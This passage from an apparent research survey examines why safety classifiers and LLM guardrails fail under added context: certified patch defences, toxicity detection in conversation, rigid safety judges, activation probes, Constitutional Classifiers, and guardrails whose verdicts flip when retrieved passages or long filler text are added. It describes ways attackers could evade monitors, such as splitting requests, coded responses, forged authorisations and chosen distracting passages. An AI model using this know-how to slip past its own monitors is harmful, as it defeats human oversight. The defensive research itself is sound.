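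Regular retraining is a serious alternative, and Lowd and Meek found it promising against good words in early tests. Herzog and colleagues let attackers disguise every malicious app, but also let the disguised apps enter the monthly retraining. Without the monotone constraint, their detector reached an F1 of 36.7, close to the 38.4 of MalSets, the constrained version. The unconstrained version fell to 30.3 when attackers kept adding code until the detector was confident enough not to request a label. The constraint therefore raised F1 by 1.7 to 8.1 points under constant attack, but lowered it by 9.7 points when there was no attack. If attacks are rare and analysts can reliably label disguised apps, retraining may be the better choice. The guarantee is worth more than these averages suggest where a single miss could be disastrous or nobody would recognise the disguised cases. When disguised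 apps never entered the training data, the strongest attack evaded the unconstrained version 96.5% of the time.

### Why images need a different guarantee

Monotonicity does not carry over directly to images. An attacker can add content to a file without removing any, but a photograph has a fixed number of pixels, so every patch replaces some of them. Fleshman and colleagues also tried non-negative weights on image classifiers and found a limited benefit, which stronger attacks overcame.

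Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, instead asked whether a particular object stays detectable whatever pattern an attacker puts inside one small patch. The answer depends heavily on where the patch is, so they distinguished three threat models, which are assumptions about what the attacker can do:

- An over-patch lies on the object.
- A close-patch lies near the object.
- A far-patch lies farther away.

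An over-patch changes the target itself, like the patterned shirts. Close-patches and far-patches change only the context, like the pattern in the corner.

DetectorGuard combines an ordinary object detector with a second network that only estimates where objects are. Each output of this second network depends on a square of 33 by 33 pixels. The patch in the main experiments measured 32 by 32 pixels in a picture of 416 by 416, so it could affect only a small part of the network's map. The network also sets negative evidence to zero before adding up the local results. To hide an object, a patch can therefore only erase the positive evidence in the area it affects. It cannot produce negative evidence that cancels the positive evidence elsewhere, just as added code cannot in a non-negative malware detector.

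DetectorGuard then compares the two outputs. If the second network indicates an object where the ordinary detector has found nothing, it raises an alert. If the ordinary detector has found an object that the second network missed, it keeps the ordinary detector's result. Shrinking the receptive field of YOLOv2 lowered its average precision by about 17 points, but DetectorGuard loses less than one point because its second network, which also has a small receptive field, only checks for missed objects and does not have to name them. With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 4.0% of clean PASCAL VOC pictures and 1.6% of COCO pictures.

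Xiang and Mittal certified some objects by proving that no pattern in any permitted position could hide them without triggering an alert. For each position, they assumed that the patch erased all the evidence it could reach and checked whether enough was left. The share of all real objects that pass this test, called certified recall, was 24.6% for far-patches, 18.6% for close-patches and 7.5% for over-patches on PASCAL VOC with YOLOv4. These are lower bounds, since an uncertified object might still survive every attack designed so far.

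### Covering half the picture

ObjectSeeker raised these figures considerably. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker has no influence on what the detector finds in the rest of the picture. The difficulty is that the defender does not know where the patch is or how large it is. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, solved this by covering one half of the picture after another:

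1. ObjectSeeker draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the picture.
2. For each line, it makes one copy with everything on one side covered and another with everything on the other side covered, for a total of 120 copies.
3. It runs an ordinary object detector on the original picture and on every copy.
4. It discards a box found in a copy if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same category from the original picture, since both probably show the same object.
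5. It groups the remaining boxes that overlap, merges each group into one box and adds the results to the detections from the original picture.

Suppose a patch on the left side of the original picture makes the detector miss a pedestrian on the right. Any line that runs between them produces a copy in which the patch is covered and the pedestrian is fully visible. The detector can find the pedestrian in that copy, and step 4 does not discard the box because the original has no matching box.

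An attacker who knows the method might try to exploit step 4 by creating a false box in the original picture, so that ObjectSeeker discards the genuine one. But the false box must cover more than 60% of the genuine one, and this forces it to overlap the pedestrian too. If B is the area of the genuine box, O is the part of that area outside the object and G is the area of the object, then the surviving box covers more than this share of the object:

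(0.6 × B − O) / G

If a genuine box has an area of 100, with 10 of that outside an object whose area is 200, the share is (60 − 10) / 200 = 25%. So the attacker can make the final box less precise but cannot remove it. The researchers certified an object if, for every permitted patch position, at least one copy without the patch produced a box for which this share was above zero.

The ObjectSeeker paper compares ObjectSeeker with DetectorGuard using the same detector, a version of Mask R-CNN, and a square patch covering 1% of the picture. The detector's threshold was set so that it found 80% of the objects in clean PASCAL VOC pictures and 60% in clean COCO pictures. DetectorGuard guarantees only a detection or an alert, so it is fairest to compare it with the version of ObjectSeeker that ignores categories.

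| Photographs | Patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, ignoring category | ObjectSeeker, correct category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Far | 31.2% | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | Close | 23.0% | 58.0% | 55.2% |
| PASCAL VOC | Over | 10.4% | 26.9% | 22.5% |
| COCO | Far | 11.4% | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| COCO | Close | 6.8% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| COCO | Over | 2.4% | 14.2% | 11.7% |

ObjectSeeker more than doubled certified recall on PASCAL VOC and at least tripled it on COCO, without raising alerts. It loses only about one point of average precision on clean pictures. Its results for close-patches and far-patches hardly changed when the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the picture. The corner patch that hid pedestrians from YOLOv2 falls within this range, at 5.8%.

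For far-patches on PASCAL VOC, the 68.0% is not far below the 80% that the detector finds in clean pictures. Some of the gap probably arises because the method counts a box from a covered copy only if the detector's confidence is at least 0.8. It uses this threshold because 120 copies offer many opportunities for false detections. Covering half the picture also removes context that might have helped the detector recognise the object. Over-patches are harder to defend against because the patch can cover the most recognisable part of the object, or even all of a small one.

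These guarantees are limited in several ways. An object counts as certified if ObjectSeeker always produces a box of the right category that overlaps it, and in the main results any overlap counts, however small. Checking a certificate requires knowing where the real objects are. Researchers can therefore calculate certified recall for a labelled collection, but a car's software cannot determine whether the pedestrian in front of it is among the certified 68%. The guarantee also assumes a single patch. When Xiang and colleagues allowed two patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture, and extended the masks to match, certified recall with another detector, YOLOR, was 51.7% for far-patches and 24.6% for close-patches. That test used 200 pictures and a small sample of the possible patch positions.

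The method also needs a lot of computation, since the detector has to process 120 additional pictures for each original. The researchers reached 25 pictures per second on PASCAL VOC with eight graphics processors and other optimisations, and they suggest that real-time systems could apply the method to only some frames. But the proof allows the attacker to use any pixel values, and printed patterns are much weaker in front of a real camera, so the certified figures probably understate the protection against physical attacks.

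### What the guarantees leave out

A monotone detector protects against additions but not against removal or rewriting. Spammers were already writing "vi@gra" when Lowd and Meek studied good words, which removes a suspicious word instead of outweighing it. Malware writers can hide a program's features by compressing or encrypting it, a technique called packing. Fleshman and colleagues argue that blocking the easiest attack is still valuable because it forces attackers to use harder ones. This argument is more convincing for malware, which has to keep working after any change, than for text, where a language model can rewrite a whole message in seconds.

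The guarantees also concern missed threats, not false alarms. Added content can raise a monotone detector's score but never lower it, so someone can cause false alarms by inserting suspicious features into harmless files. Fleshman and colleagues assume that the author of a harmless program has no reason to do this, but a rival or a saboteur might. Frequent false alarms could lead people to ignore the monitor. Herzog and colleagues mention that attackers could also add malicious features to harmless apps to corrupt the data used for retraining.

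The image defences have a similar gap. Xiang and Mittal suggest a second classifier to catch invented objects, but they do not prove that it works. ObjectSeeker adds any box from its 120 copies that does not match one in the original, so a false object that a patch creates in just one copy may appear in the final result.

A detector that checks a file in sections and raises an alarm when any section looks dangerous is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long file, even without an attacker, because each section adds a small chance of error. The same problem affects detectors that scan the regions of an image or the chunks of a long text. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more weak signs of danger go undetected.

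Finally, a monotone detector cannot lower its score when context rightly excuses the target. A monotone version of the camera monitor could not lower its danger estimate when the street was full of umbrellas, so it would have to raise more false alarms in the rain or miss more guns on dry evenings. A monotone guardrail also could not drop an alarm about a request for attack code because of a genuine contract for a security test. If it could, an attacker could stop the alarm by adding a convincing forgery. One solution is to apply the monotone constraint only to content that an attacker could have written, and to let only records that the attacker cannot change lower the score.

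## When should context change the verdict?

A classifier that ignored context would be safe from contextual manipulation, but it would misjudge targets whose meaning depends on their surroundings. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forum post that reads "Keep the hell out". A moderator would probably take it for abuse, unless the previous post had asked for a film title containing "hell out".

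### Toxic comments in conversation

The basic measurements come from research on online abuse, done before large language models were common in moderation. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. Three people from each group judged each comment. The groups reached opposite verdicts on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine of these were judged harmless without context and toxic with it, and the other four were judged toxic without context and harmless with it.

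That effect is larger than it sounds because toxic comments were rare too. The group with context found 16 of them, and the group without it judged nine of those harmless. Measured against the labels made with context, the group without it had a recall of only 44% (7 of 16). Some of the 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement, since the experiment did not measure how often two groups differ when both see the same thing.

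Pavlopoulos and his co-authors then collected labels for another 20,000 comments and compared classifiers that received the previous comment with classifiers that did not. Context did not consistently improve performance. The largest gain in the area under the ROC curve, from 78.1% to 81.7%, was not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that comments whose label depends on context were too rare for the classifiers to learn from or to affect the test scores much.

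Xenos and colleagues examined this explanation with 10,000 posts that ten annotators had already labelled without seeing the previous post. Five new annotators labelled each post with the previous one in view. The toxic-or-not label stayed the same for 94.7% of posts. The share of annotators who called a post toxic fell in 24.3% of cases and rose in 9.6%, so context more often made these posts seem less toxic, whereas it had more often made the Wikipedia comments seem more toxic. 70% of the original annotators found one post toxic because it accused someone of bigotry, but none of the new annotators did after seeing that it answered a hostile remark about immigrants.

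The researchers also ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, with and without the previous post. Including that post clearly reduced Perspective's errors only where seeing it had shifted the annotators' score by at least 20 percentage points. The benefit was not visible in the average over the whole collection. A monitor can therefore score well on a general test while failing on most of the cases that require context.

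A changed label doesn't prove that the context was relevant, however. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), one of the researchers examined 1,070 tweets, 12% of a larger collection, whose labels had changed when annotators saw the preceding tweets. The reasons were:

- In 55% of cases, the annotators needed the context to judge the tweet.
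- In 21%, they had made a mistake without context, although the tweet alone was enough for a correct verdict.
- In 10%, they made a mistake after seeing the context, possibly because the tone of the conversation misled them.
- In 14%, the tweet was unclear either way, so the choice was arbitrary.

These figures depend on one person's judgement, but they suggest that only about half of the changes reflected a real need for context, and that irrelevant surroundings can mislead people as well as machines.

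Later results remain mixed. *Context Matters* (2025) reports that features of the surrounding conversation greatly improved detection of abusive replies. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), a short description of the context helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, find 331 toxic comments in a collection of 4,500 that it had missed without the description. But *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites studies in which generic context had little effect or made classifiers worse. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) tested language models on Reddit comments in six languages, which annotators had labelled in the context of their threads. The models did better than chance but left much room for improvement. According to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech,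 Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), most systems still classify comments in isolation.

### Judges that are too rigid

Developers now often use a language model as a safety judge, giving it a written policy and asking whether a request is safe. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers first gave the judges 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, which were probably missing from many of the models' training data. Each judge classified every request with and without a short explanation of the unfamiliar term, and the researchers calculated its flip rate.

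The explanation makes the right answer easier to find without changing it, so a good judge should change only its wrong verdicts. The researchers therefore also measured F1, which the explanations raised by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms brought no consistent gain, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words, which fits the rule that context matters most when evidence from the target is weak. Explanations taken from unrelated requests barely affected F1 on average, although changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

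The judges adapted much less when the policy itself changed. Under one modified policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a listed subject was unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the original policy from the prompt also hardly affected accuracy. Someone who tested these judges only with a conventional policy might conclude that the judges were following it, when they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

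The judges could follow unusual rules when these did not conflict with their training. Most correctly applied a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The judges also changed their verdicts more than twice as often when Alloula and her co-authors kept the modified policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with two numbered categories. These extra changes did not always improve accuracy. On the multilingual requests, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1% under the first modified policy. Under the stricter policy, when the judges assessed responses as well as requests, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing.

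A judge's failure to follow a new policy can also be useful. Under the ball-sports policy, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya still flagged many of the multilingual requests, some of which were harmful. This counts as an error in the experiment because none of the requests mentioned sports. But if an attacker had inserted that policy into the prompt, the same behaviour would have been a defence. Whether a judge should follow a new policy depends on who wrote it, and the judge can't tell that from the wording alone.

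### Probes that recognise the topic

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Probes need little compute, so they are attractive as monitors. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can distinguish a harmful request from legitimate work on the same topic, such as adapting a malicious program for an attack versus analysing one during an authorised investigation.

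He fitted probes for five open models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones. If z(x) is the list of activations for request x, and μ is the average of these lists over a group of requests, the probe's score is:

score(x) = v · z(x), where v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A request scores higher the further it lies in the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to new material. The main test used 70 pairs of requests on matching topics.

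| Test material | Area under the ROC curve | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mix of topics | 0.996–0.999 | 94–98% | 0–1% |
| Matched pairs | 0.70–0.86 | 94–100% | 69–99% |

The probes still scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a monitor needs one threshold for all requests. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in a pair about malware, and 6 and 5 in a pair about fraud. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about fraud also blocks the harmless one about malware. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%. Other types of probe, trained on the same broad data, blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

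The activations did contain useful information about the difference. For three of the models, probes trained directly on matched pairs had average error rates of 4% to 11% on unseen pairs. However, a classifier that used only the words in the requests also did well after such training, so the synthetic pairs may contain telltale wording. The requests in a pair also differ in what they ask for, not just in context. No probe can determine from the request alone whether a claimed authorisation is genuine.

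*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a test without such wording shortcuts. Each group in the test combines two rules with two scenarios so that every rule and every scenario appears once in a violation and once in a permitted case. Neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the answer alone, so a detector has to combine them. Every detector had access to the context, but activation probes scored about 0.50 on the area under the ROC curve, the level of guessing, as did the guardrails Llama Guard 3 (0.500) and Qwen3Guard (0.515). An eight-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to reason step by step scored 0.849 on a smaller sample and got all four combinations right in about three quarters of the groups.

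### Giving the monitor the missing context

Some monitors fail because they never receive the relevant context. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) wrote 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful. In one, a process is writing a lot of data to a file server. If it is the nightly archiving job, an AI agent can safely log the activity and wait for a person to review it. If the process is encrypting thousands of files, the agent should stop it at once.

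Three guardrails given only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices, because they could not distinguish waiting during a routine job from waiting during an attack. A judge also given the system's state caught all 24 and blocked none of the 24 correct interventions. This result is an upper bound, because the researchers gave the judge exactly the information that made each action harmful. A real monitor would have to find that information among other details and determine whether it was reliable.

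Choi and Kwon also asked 12 models to choose actions themselves. When a factual update made a model's original safe choice harmful, the model still kept it in 32.4% of cases on average, compared with 15.1% for everyday commonsense questions. Lack of understanding explains only part of this. Three models tested further correctly predicted the harm in 84.7% of the cases where they had kept the harmful choice. Telling seven of the models that the update was unverified raised the rate of keeping the original choice from 25.0% to 44.4%, so some of the reluctance to switch may be reasonable caution about information that could be false.

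Anthropic gave more context to the classifiers that protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden answers by evading safeguards. Its earlier system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this separation by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by getting a response in coded language that made sense only together with the request. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which assesses the response as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it.

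Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system (0.01871 per thousand) and two in 226,000 queries to the new one (0.00885 per thousand). Both systems had thresholds that blocked 0.1% of a standard set of conversations. The rate fell by more than half, but the counts of vulnerabilities are small. If every query had the same chance of success against either system, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. The new system also used a larger model to assess outputs, which made it about 50% more expensive and may account for some of the improvement.

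To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight activation probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger stage. False alarms from the probe matter less here than in Schwarz's tests because flagged exchanges get a second check instead of being refused immediately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and increased compute by about 1%. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

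### Two opposite errors

A monitor can miss context that matters, as the guardrails did when they had no access to the state of the file server, or change its verdict because of an irrelevant document. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, found another form of the second error. Safeguards were more likely to label a response harmful when the request was harmful, regardless of whether the response itself was, so they could flag even a polite refusal.

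Testing for both errors requires pairs of cases in which only the context changes. The right verdict changes in some pairs and stays the same in others.

| Pair of cases | Monitor changes its verdict | Monitor keeps its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Context matters: an agent waits for review during routine archiving, then during an attack on the files | Correct, if it goes from safe to dangerous | Error: ignores context that matters |
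| Context does not matter: a harmful request arrives alone, then with an unrelated article | Error: obeys context that does not matter | Correct, if it flags the request both times |

The flip rate counts every change in the middle column, correct or not. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, the context should change the verdict in ten of them, and every monitor gets the first case in each pair right. A monitor that never changes its verdict has a flip rate of 0% and makes ten errors. One that changes its verdict in only those ten pairs has a flip rate of 10% and makes no errors. One that instead changes its verdict in ten of the other 90 pairs also has a flip rate of 10%, but it makes 20 errors.

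Results for the two kinds of pair therefore need to be reported separately. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) finds that four judges reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewording of a policy as to changes in its meaning. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) reports better results for JudiAct, a guardrail for text and images. When the rules changed in substance, JudiAct scored 70.18% on a combined measure of diagnosis and correct action, compared with 17.71% for an 8B model. When only the order or the identifiers of the rules changed, it kept the correct action in 88.89% of cases.

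## Do guardrails change their verdict when harmless documents are added?

In a test of five guardrails on thousands of harmful requests, adding encyclopedia articles changed the verdict about one time in ten, usually from correct to incorrect.

The study examined retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's query and adds them to the prompt before the language model answers. This lets the model use information that was missing from its training data. A guardrail that screens the full prompt also receives these passages, which were added only to help the model answer.

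### The paired test

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven safety benchmarks. For each query, they retrieved the five best matches from almost 28 million English Wikipedia passages using BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Each guardrail judged each query twice, once alone and once with its five passages.

Output guardrails judge a model's response, so testing them first required generating responses. Eight language models answered the queries with the passages in the prompt, which produced 54,179 responses. The guardrails then judged each one twice, with the same response shown once after the query alone and once after the query and its passages.

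Three of the guardrails were versions of Llama Guard, a family of models trained as guardrails. The other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose models that the researchers prompted to act as guardrails.

### Results for queries

The passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on queries, averaged over the five guardrails, with a range from 3% to 24%. Every query was harmful, so each negative flip was a new miss and each positive flip a new catch:

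change in miss rate = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

The miss rate rose by an average of 7.3 points. Together with the flip rate, this implies that for every 100 harmful queries, the guardrails newly missed about nine and newly caught about two. Llama Guard 4 did worst, flipping on 24% of queries. Of those flips, 90% were negative, so it missed about 19 more queries in every hundred. The average share of negative flips was 72%, counting each guardrail equally regardless of how often it flipped.

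Some flips may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to prevent this. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reran identical prompts and found that between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts changed between runs, depending on the judge. She and colleagues' flip rate doesn't correct for this noise, so the passages may have had little effect on a guardrail with a flip rate of 3%. But noise should produce as many positive flips as negative ones, so it can't explain why negative flips were so much more common.

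### Results for responses

Verdicts on responses flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. The guardrails also ranked differently for responses than for queries. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guardrail for queries but the least stable for responses. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable for queries but more stable than the other two Llama Guards for responses. Developers therefore can't assume that a guardrail will be stable in one role because it is stable in the other.

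The responses had no safety labels, so the researchers labelled a sample of 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail. They judged that 64% of these flips changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. The share ranged from 80% for Llama Guard 4 to 33% for Llama Guard 3, for which the passages corrected more errors than they caused. The figures for each guardrail are rough because they are based on only 30 cases.

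She and colleagues conclude that the passages often make output guardrails miss harmful content they had previously flagged. But a negative flip on a response can also be a new false alarm. The researchers labelled another 50 flips on responses to harmless queries, bringing the sample to 200. Of these, 127 were negative but only 107 went from unsafe to safe, so at least 20 of the negative flips were new false alarms.

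### Number and relevance of the passages

One passage caused most of the flips. For GPT-oss-20B judging responses, the flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Extra passages raised the rate by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points for the other output guardrails, and it also changed little for most input guardrails. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although very long inputs create other problems.

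However, extra passages can do harm that the flip rate doesn't show. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on queries were negative, so new catches nearly cancelled out the new misses. With ten passages, 95% were negative. Even at a constant flip rate, that shift would make the net increase in misses almost nine times as large.

Relevant passages often flipped more verdicts than random ones. Replacing them with random Wikipedia passages lowered the flip rate on queries for Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models, but raised it for Llama Guard 4 and, slightly, for Llama Guard 2. On responses, random passages lowered the rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every guardrail except GPT-oss-120B. Searching for passages by meaning instead of shared words reduced the number of flips, but many remained.

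How often the verdict flipped also depended on which model wrote the response. Responses from Gemma 7B caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 but the most in GPT-oss-20B.

### Why the passages make queries seem safer

She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only 33% of those flips were from "safe" to "unsafe", so the passages reduced false alarms overall. The passages pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the query was harmful, much as a higher alarm threshold would. The researchers suggest that guardrails may associate informational text with safety or default to "safe" when the input becomes more complicated.

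A careful reasoner would have little reason to change its verdict because of the added documents. The search system picks them automatically from the query, so they add nothing to what the query already shows about the sender's intentions. The documents could still help by explaining an unfamiliar term, as explanations of slang did for the safety judges that Alloula and colleagues tested.

Other kinds of irrelevant text can push verdicts the opposite way. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports that adding version numbers and review notes to a judge's safety policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the additions made the policy seem stricter. Some of these changes were probably noise, since the judge with the 10.5% rate also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same.

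In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced one way irrelevant text can interfere with a language model. In their example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. This cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third, relative to any word whose score stays the same. Part of the effect came from a small number of attention heads, the components that gather information from other words in the prompt. These heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer.

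This resembles dilution, because an attention head's weights add up to one, so any weight on the added text leaves less for everything else. When the researchers stopped about ten heads (1% of the total) from attending to the added text, the models recovered 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks. They did not test guardrails, but one of their five models, Llama-3.1-8B, belongs to the model family the Llama Guards are based on.

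### Simple fixes

She and colleagues tried two general remedies, and neither helped much. The first was to let the model reason for longer. For GPT-oss-120B, this lowered the flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. A smaller share of the remaining flips on queries were negative, though still a majority. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so they left it out of this comparison.

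The second remedy was a prompt instructing the guardrail to ignore retrieved passages. This lowered the flip rate for all five output guardrails and three of the five input guardrails. But for four of the five input guardrails, it also raised the share of flips that were negative, so it could make a guardrail less accurate even while reducing its flips. For example, if adding documents flips a guardrail's verdict on 10 of 100 harmful queries, and six of those flips are negative, the guardrail misses two more queries than it would without the documents. If a new prompt cuts the flips to nine but seven are negative, it misses five more.

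A more direct solution is to give the guardrail only the user's query. This works when the system itself adds the documents and can keep them separate. It doesn't help when users paste an article into their message, and it removes documents that an output guardrail may need to evaluate the response.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) takes a different approach with a guardrail called LLaDA-Guard. Instead of predicting a verdict from everything it receives, LLaDA-Guard scores how well the judged text fits each possible label, given the context. For a response, this amounts to comparing two probabilities:

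P(response | query, unsafe) and P(response | query, safe)

The aim is to tie the score to the response rather than to features of the query that often accompany unsafe responses. However, the query appears in both probabilities, so the context can still affect the verdict.

### Images that judges were told to ignore

Instructions to ignore context also failed in a very different test. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language models to judge how figuratively each of 200 sentences used a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", using four labels from fully figurative to fully literal. The models judged each sentence without an image, with an image of the sentence's intended meaning, and with an image of the opposite meaning. The prompt told them to ignore the image.

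Adding an image of the intended meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed only 11.6%. When the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went towards the meaning shown, so the judges were not simply following the pictures. Agreement with human annotators stayed at about 54% in all three conditions, so the average did not reveal the changes in individual labels.

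The task has nothing to do with safety, and many of the changes were between neighbouring labels, which is less serious than a flip from unsafe to safe. Still, the result suggests that a guardrail's verdict could change just because an attachment is present.

### True statements about the wrong case

A document's content matters more when it seems to answer the question. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied statements that are true but apply to a different person, place or time. A typical question is what the minimum wage was in California on 1 January 2015, and the misleading context correctly gives the figure for 2016. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions and tested each of six open models on those it could answer correctly without context.

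| Context supplied | Models chose the misleading answer |
|---|---|
| True statement about a different case | 29.26% |
| False statement about the right case | 75.38% |
| Correct statement and true statement about a different case | 0.91% |
| Correct statement and false statement | 21.01% |

OLMo 2 raised the first figure considerably, choosing the misleading answer 72.79% of the time while the other five models averaged 20.55%. Some of the original correct answers may also have been lucky guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, counting only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders reduced the rate from about 28% to 18%. All six models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so larger models might do better.

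In a separate test, the models recognised that the statement didn't apply in 62.4% of cases, but still chose the misleading answer in 20.3% of those cases. Telling the models to use only applicable context reduced misleading answers from 29.26% to 15.06%. However, correct answers also fell, from 56.84% to 6.99%, because the models now usually replied that they had too little information. A guardrail that reacted the same way would send most of its cases to a person.

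Guardrails could face the same problem if a request to attack one company's network came with a genuine contract for a security test of another's. The guardrail would have to check that the contract covers the request as well as that it is authentic. The table suggests that accurate information about the case at hand is a good remedy, provided that the other documents are true. When the prompt contained a false statement, the models chose the misleading answer 3.91% of the time if the correct statement came first and 38.10% of the time if the false one did.

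### Accidents and attacks

As with the image backgrounds, nobody chose the Wikipedia passages to fool a model. An attacker who tested many passages could do better than these averages, although each failed attempt might set off an alarm. Accidental flips still matter because a RAG system adds passages to every harmful query, so some will get past the guardrail without the sender trying to evade it.

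Average accuracy can hide weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the tenth of questions with the largest losses, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the test. The equivalent drop for Mistral Large 3 was as large as 53.2 points. These figures are averages over ten random fillers for each question, so an attacker who chose the worst filler could lower accuracy further.

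An attacker would probably need access to the target model to exploit this kind of filler, because the questions it affected differed from model to model. Passages that look relevant are more dangerous because an attacker could select them on one model and use them against another. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely a passage without the answer was to make a model attempt one anyway, and the same passages tended to have this effect across the seven models it tested.

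The choice of passage also made a large difference. When the prompt contained a passage with the correct answer, adding a weakly distracting passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while adding a strongly distracting one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The researchers found even more distracting passages by combining several search and writing methods and keeping the most distracting one for each question.

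Both experiments used question answering, so they don't show how much selection would raise a guardrail's miss rate. The test with random passages could provide a first estimate. She et al. drew five random sets of passages for each query and reported the average flip rate across the sets. A closer measure of what an attacker could achieve with five attempts would be the share of queries for which at least one set turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

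## Why do guardrails miss harmful passages in long texts?

Guardrails increasingly have to screen long documents, chat histories and pages of a model's reasoning, in which a harmful passage may make up less than 1% of the text. Developers have trained and tested guardrails almost entirely on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured how often guardrails still catch a harmful passage as the harmless text around it grows, and found that most miss it at the longest lengths.

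### Hiding a passage in 32,000 words

The researchers collected about 15,200 prompts and responses, each labelled harmful or harmless, from 17 safety benchmarks. They embedded each one in English Wikipedia text to reach one of eight total lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768. They placed it at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between, and used filler that was either random or similar in topic. To keep the filler harmless, they screened it with several guardrails and discarded any piece that any guardrail flagged.

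The tests covered 13 guardrails, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. With those two in the strict setting, average recall for harmful examples fell from 76.04% at 256 words to 25.10% at 32,768 words. The share of harmless examples that the guardrails correctly passed hardly changed on average. Recall fell much more for some guardrails than for others.

| Guardrail | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
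|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% |
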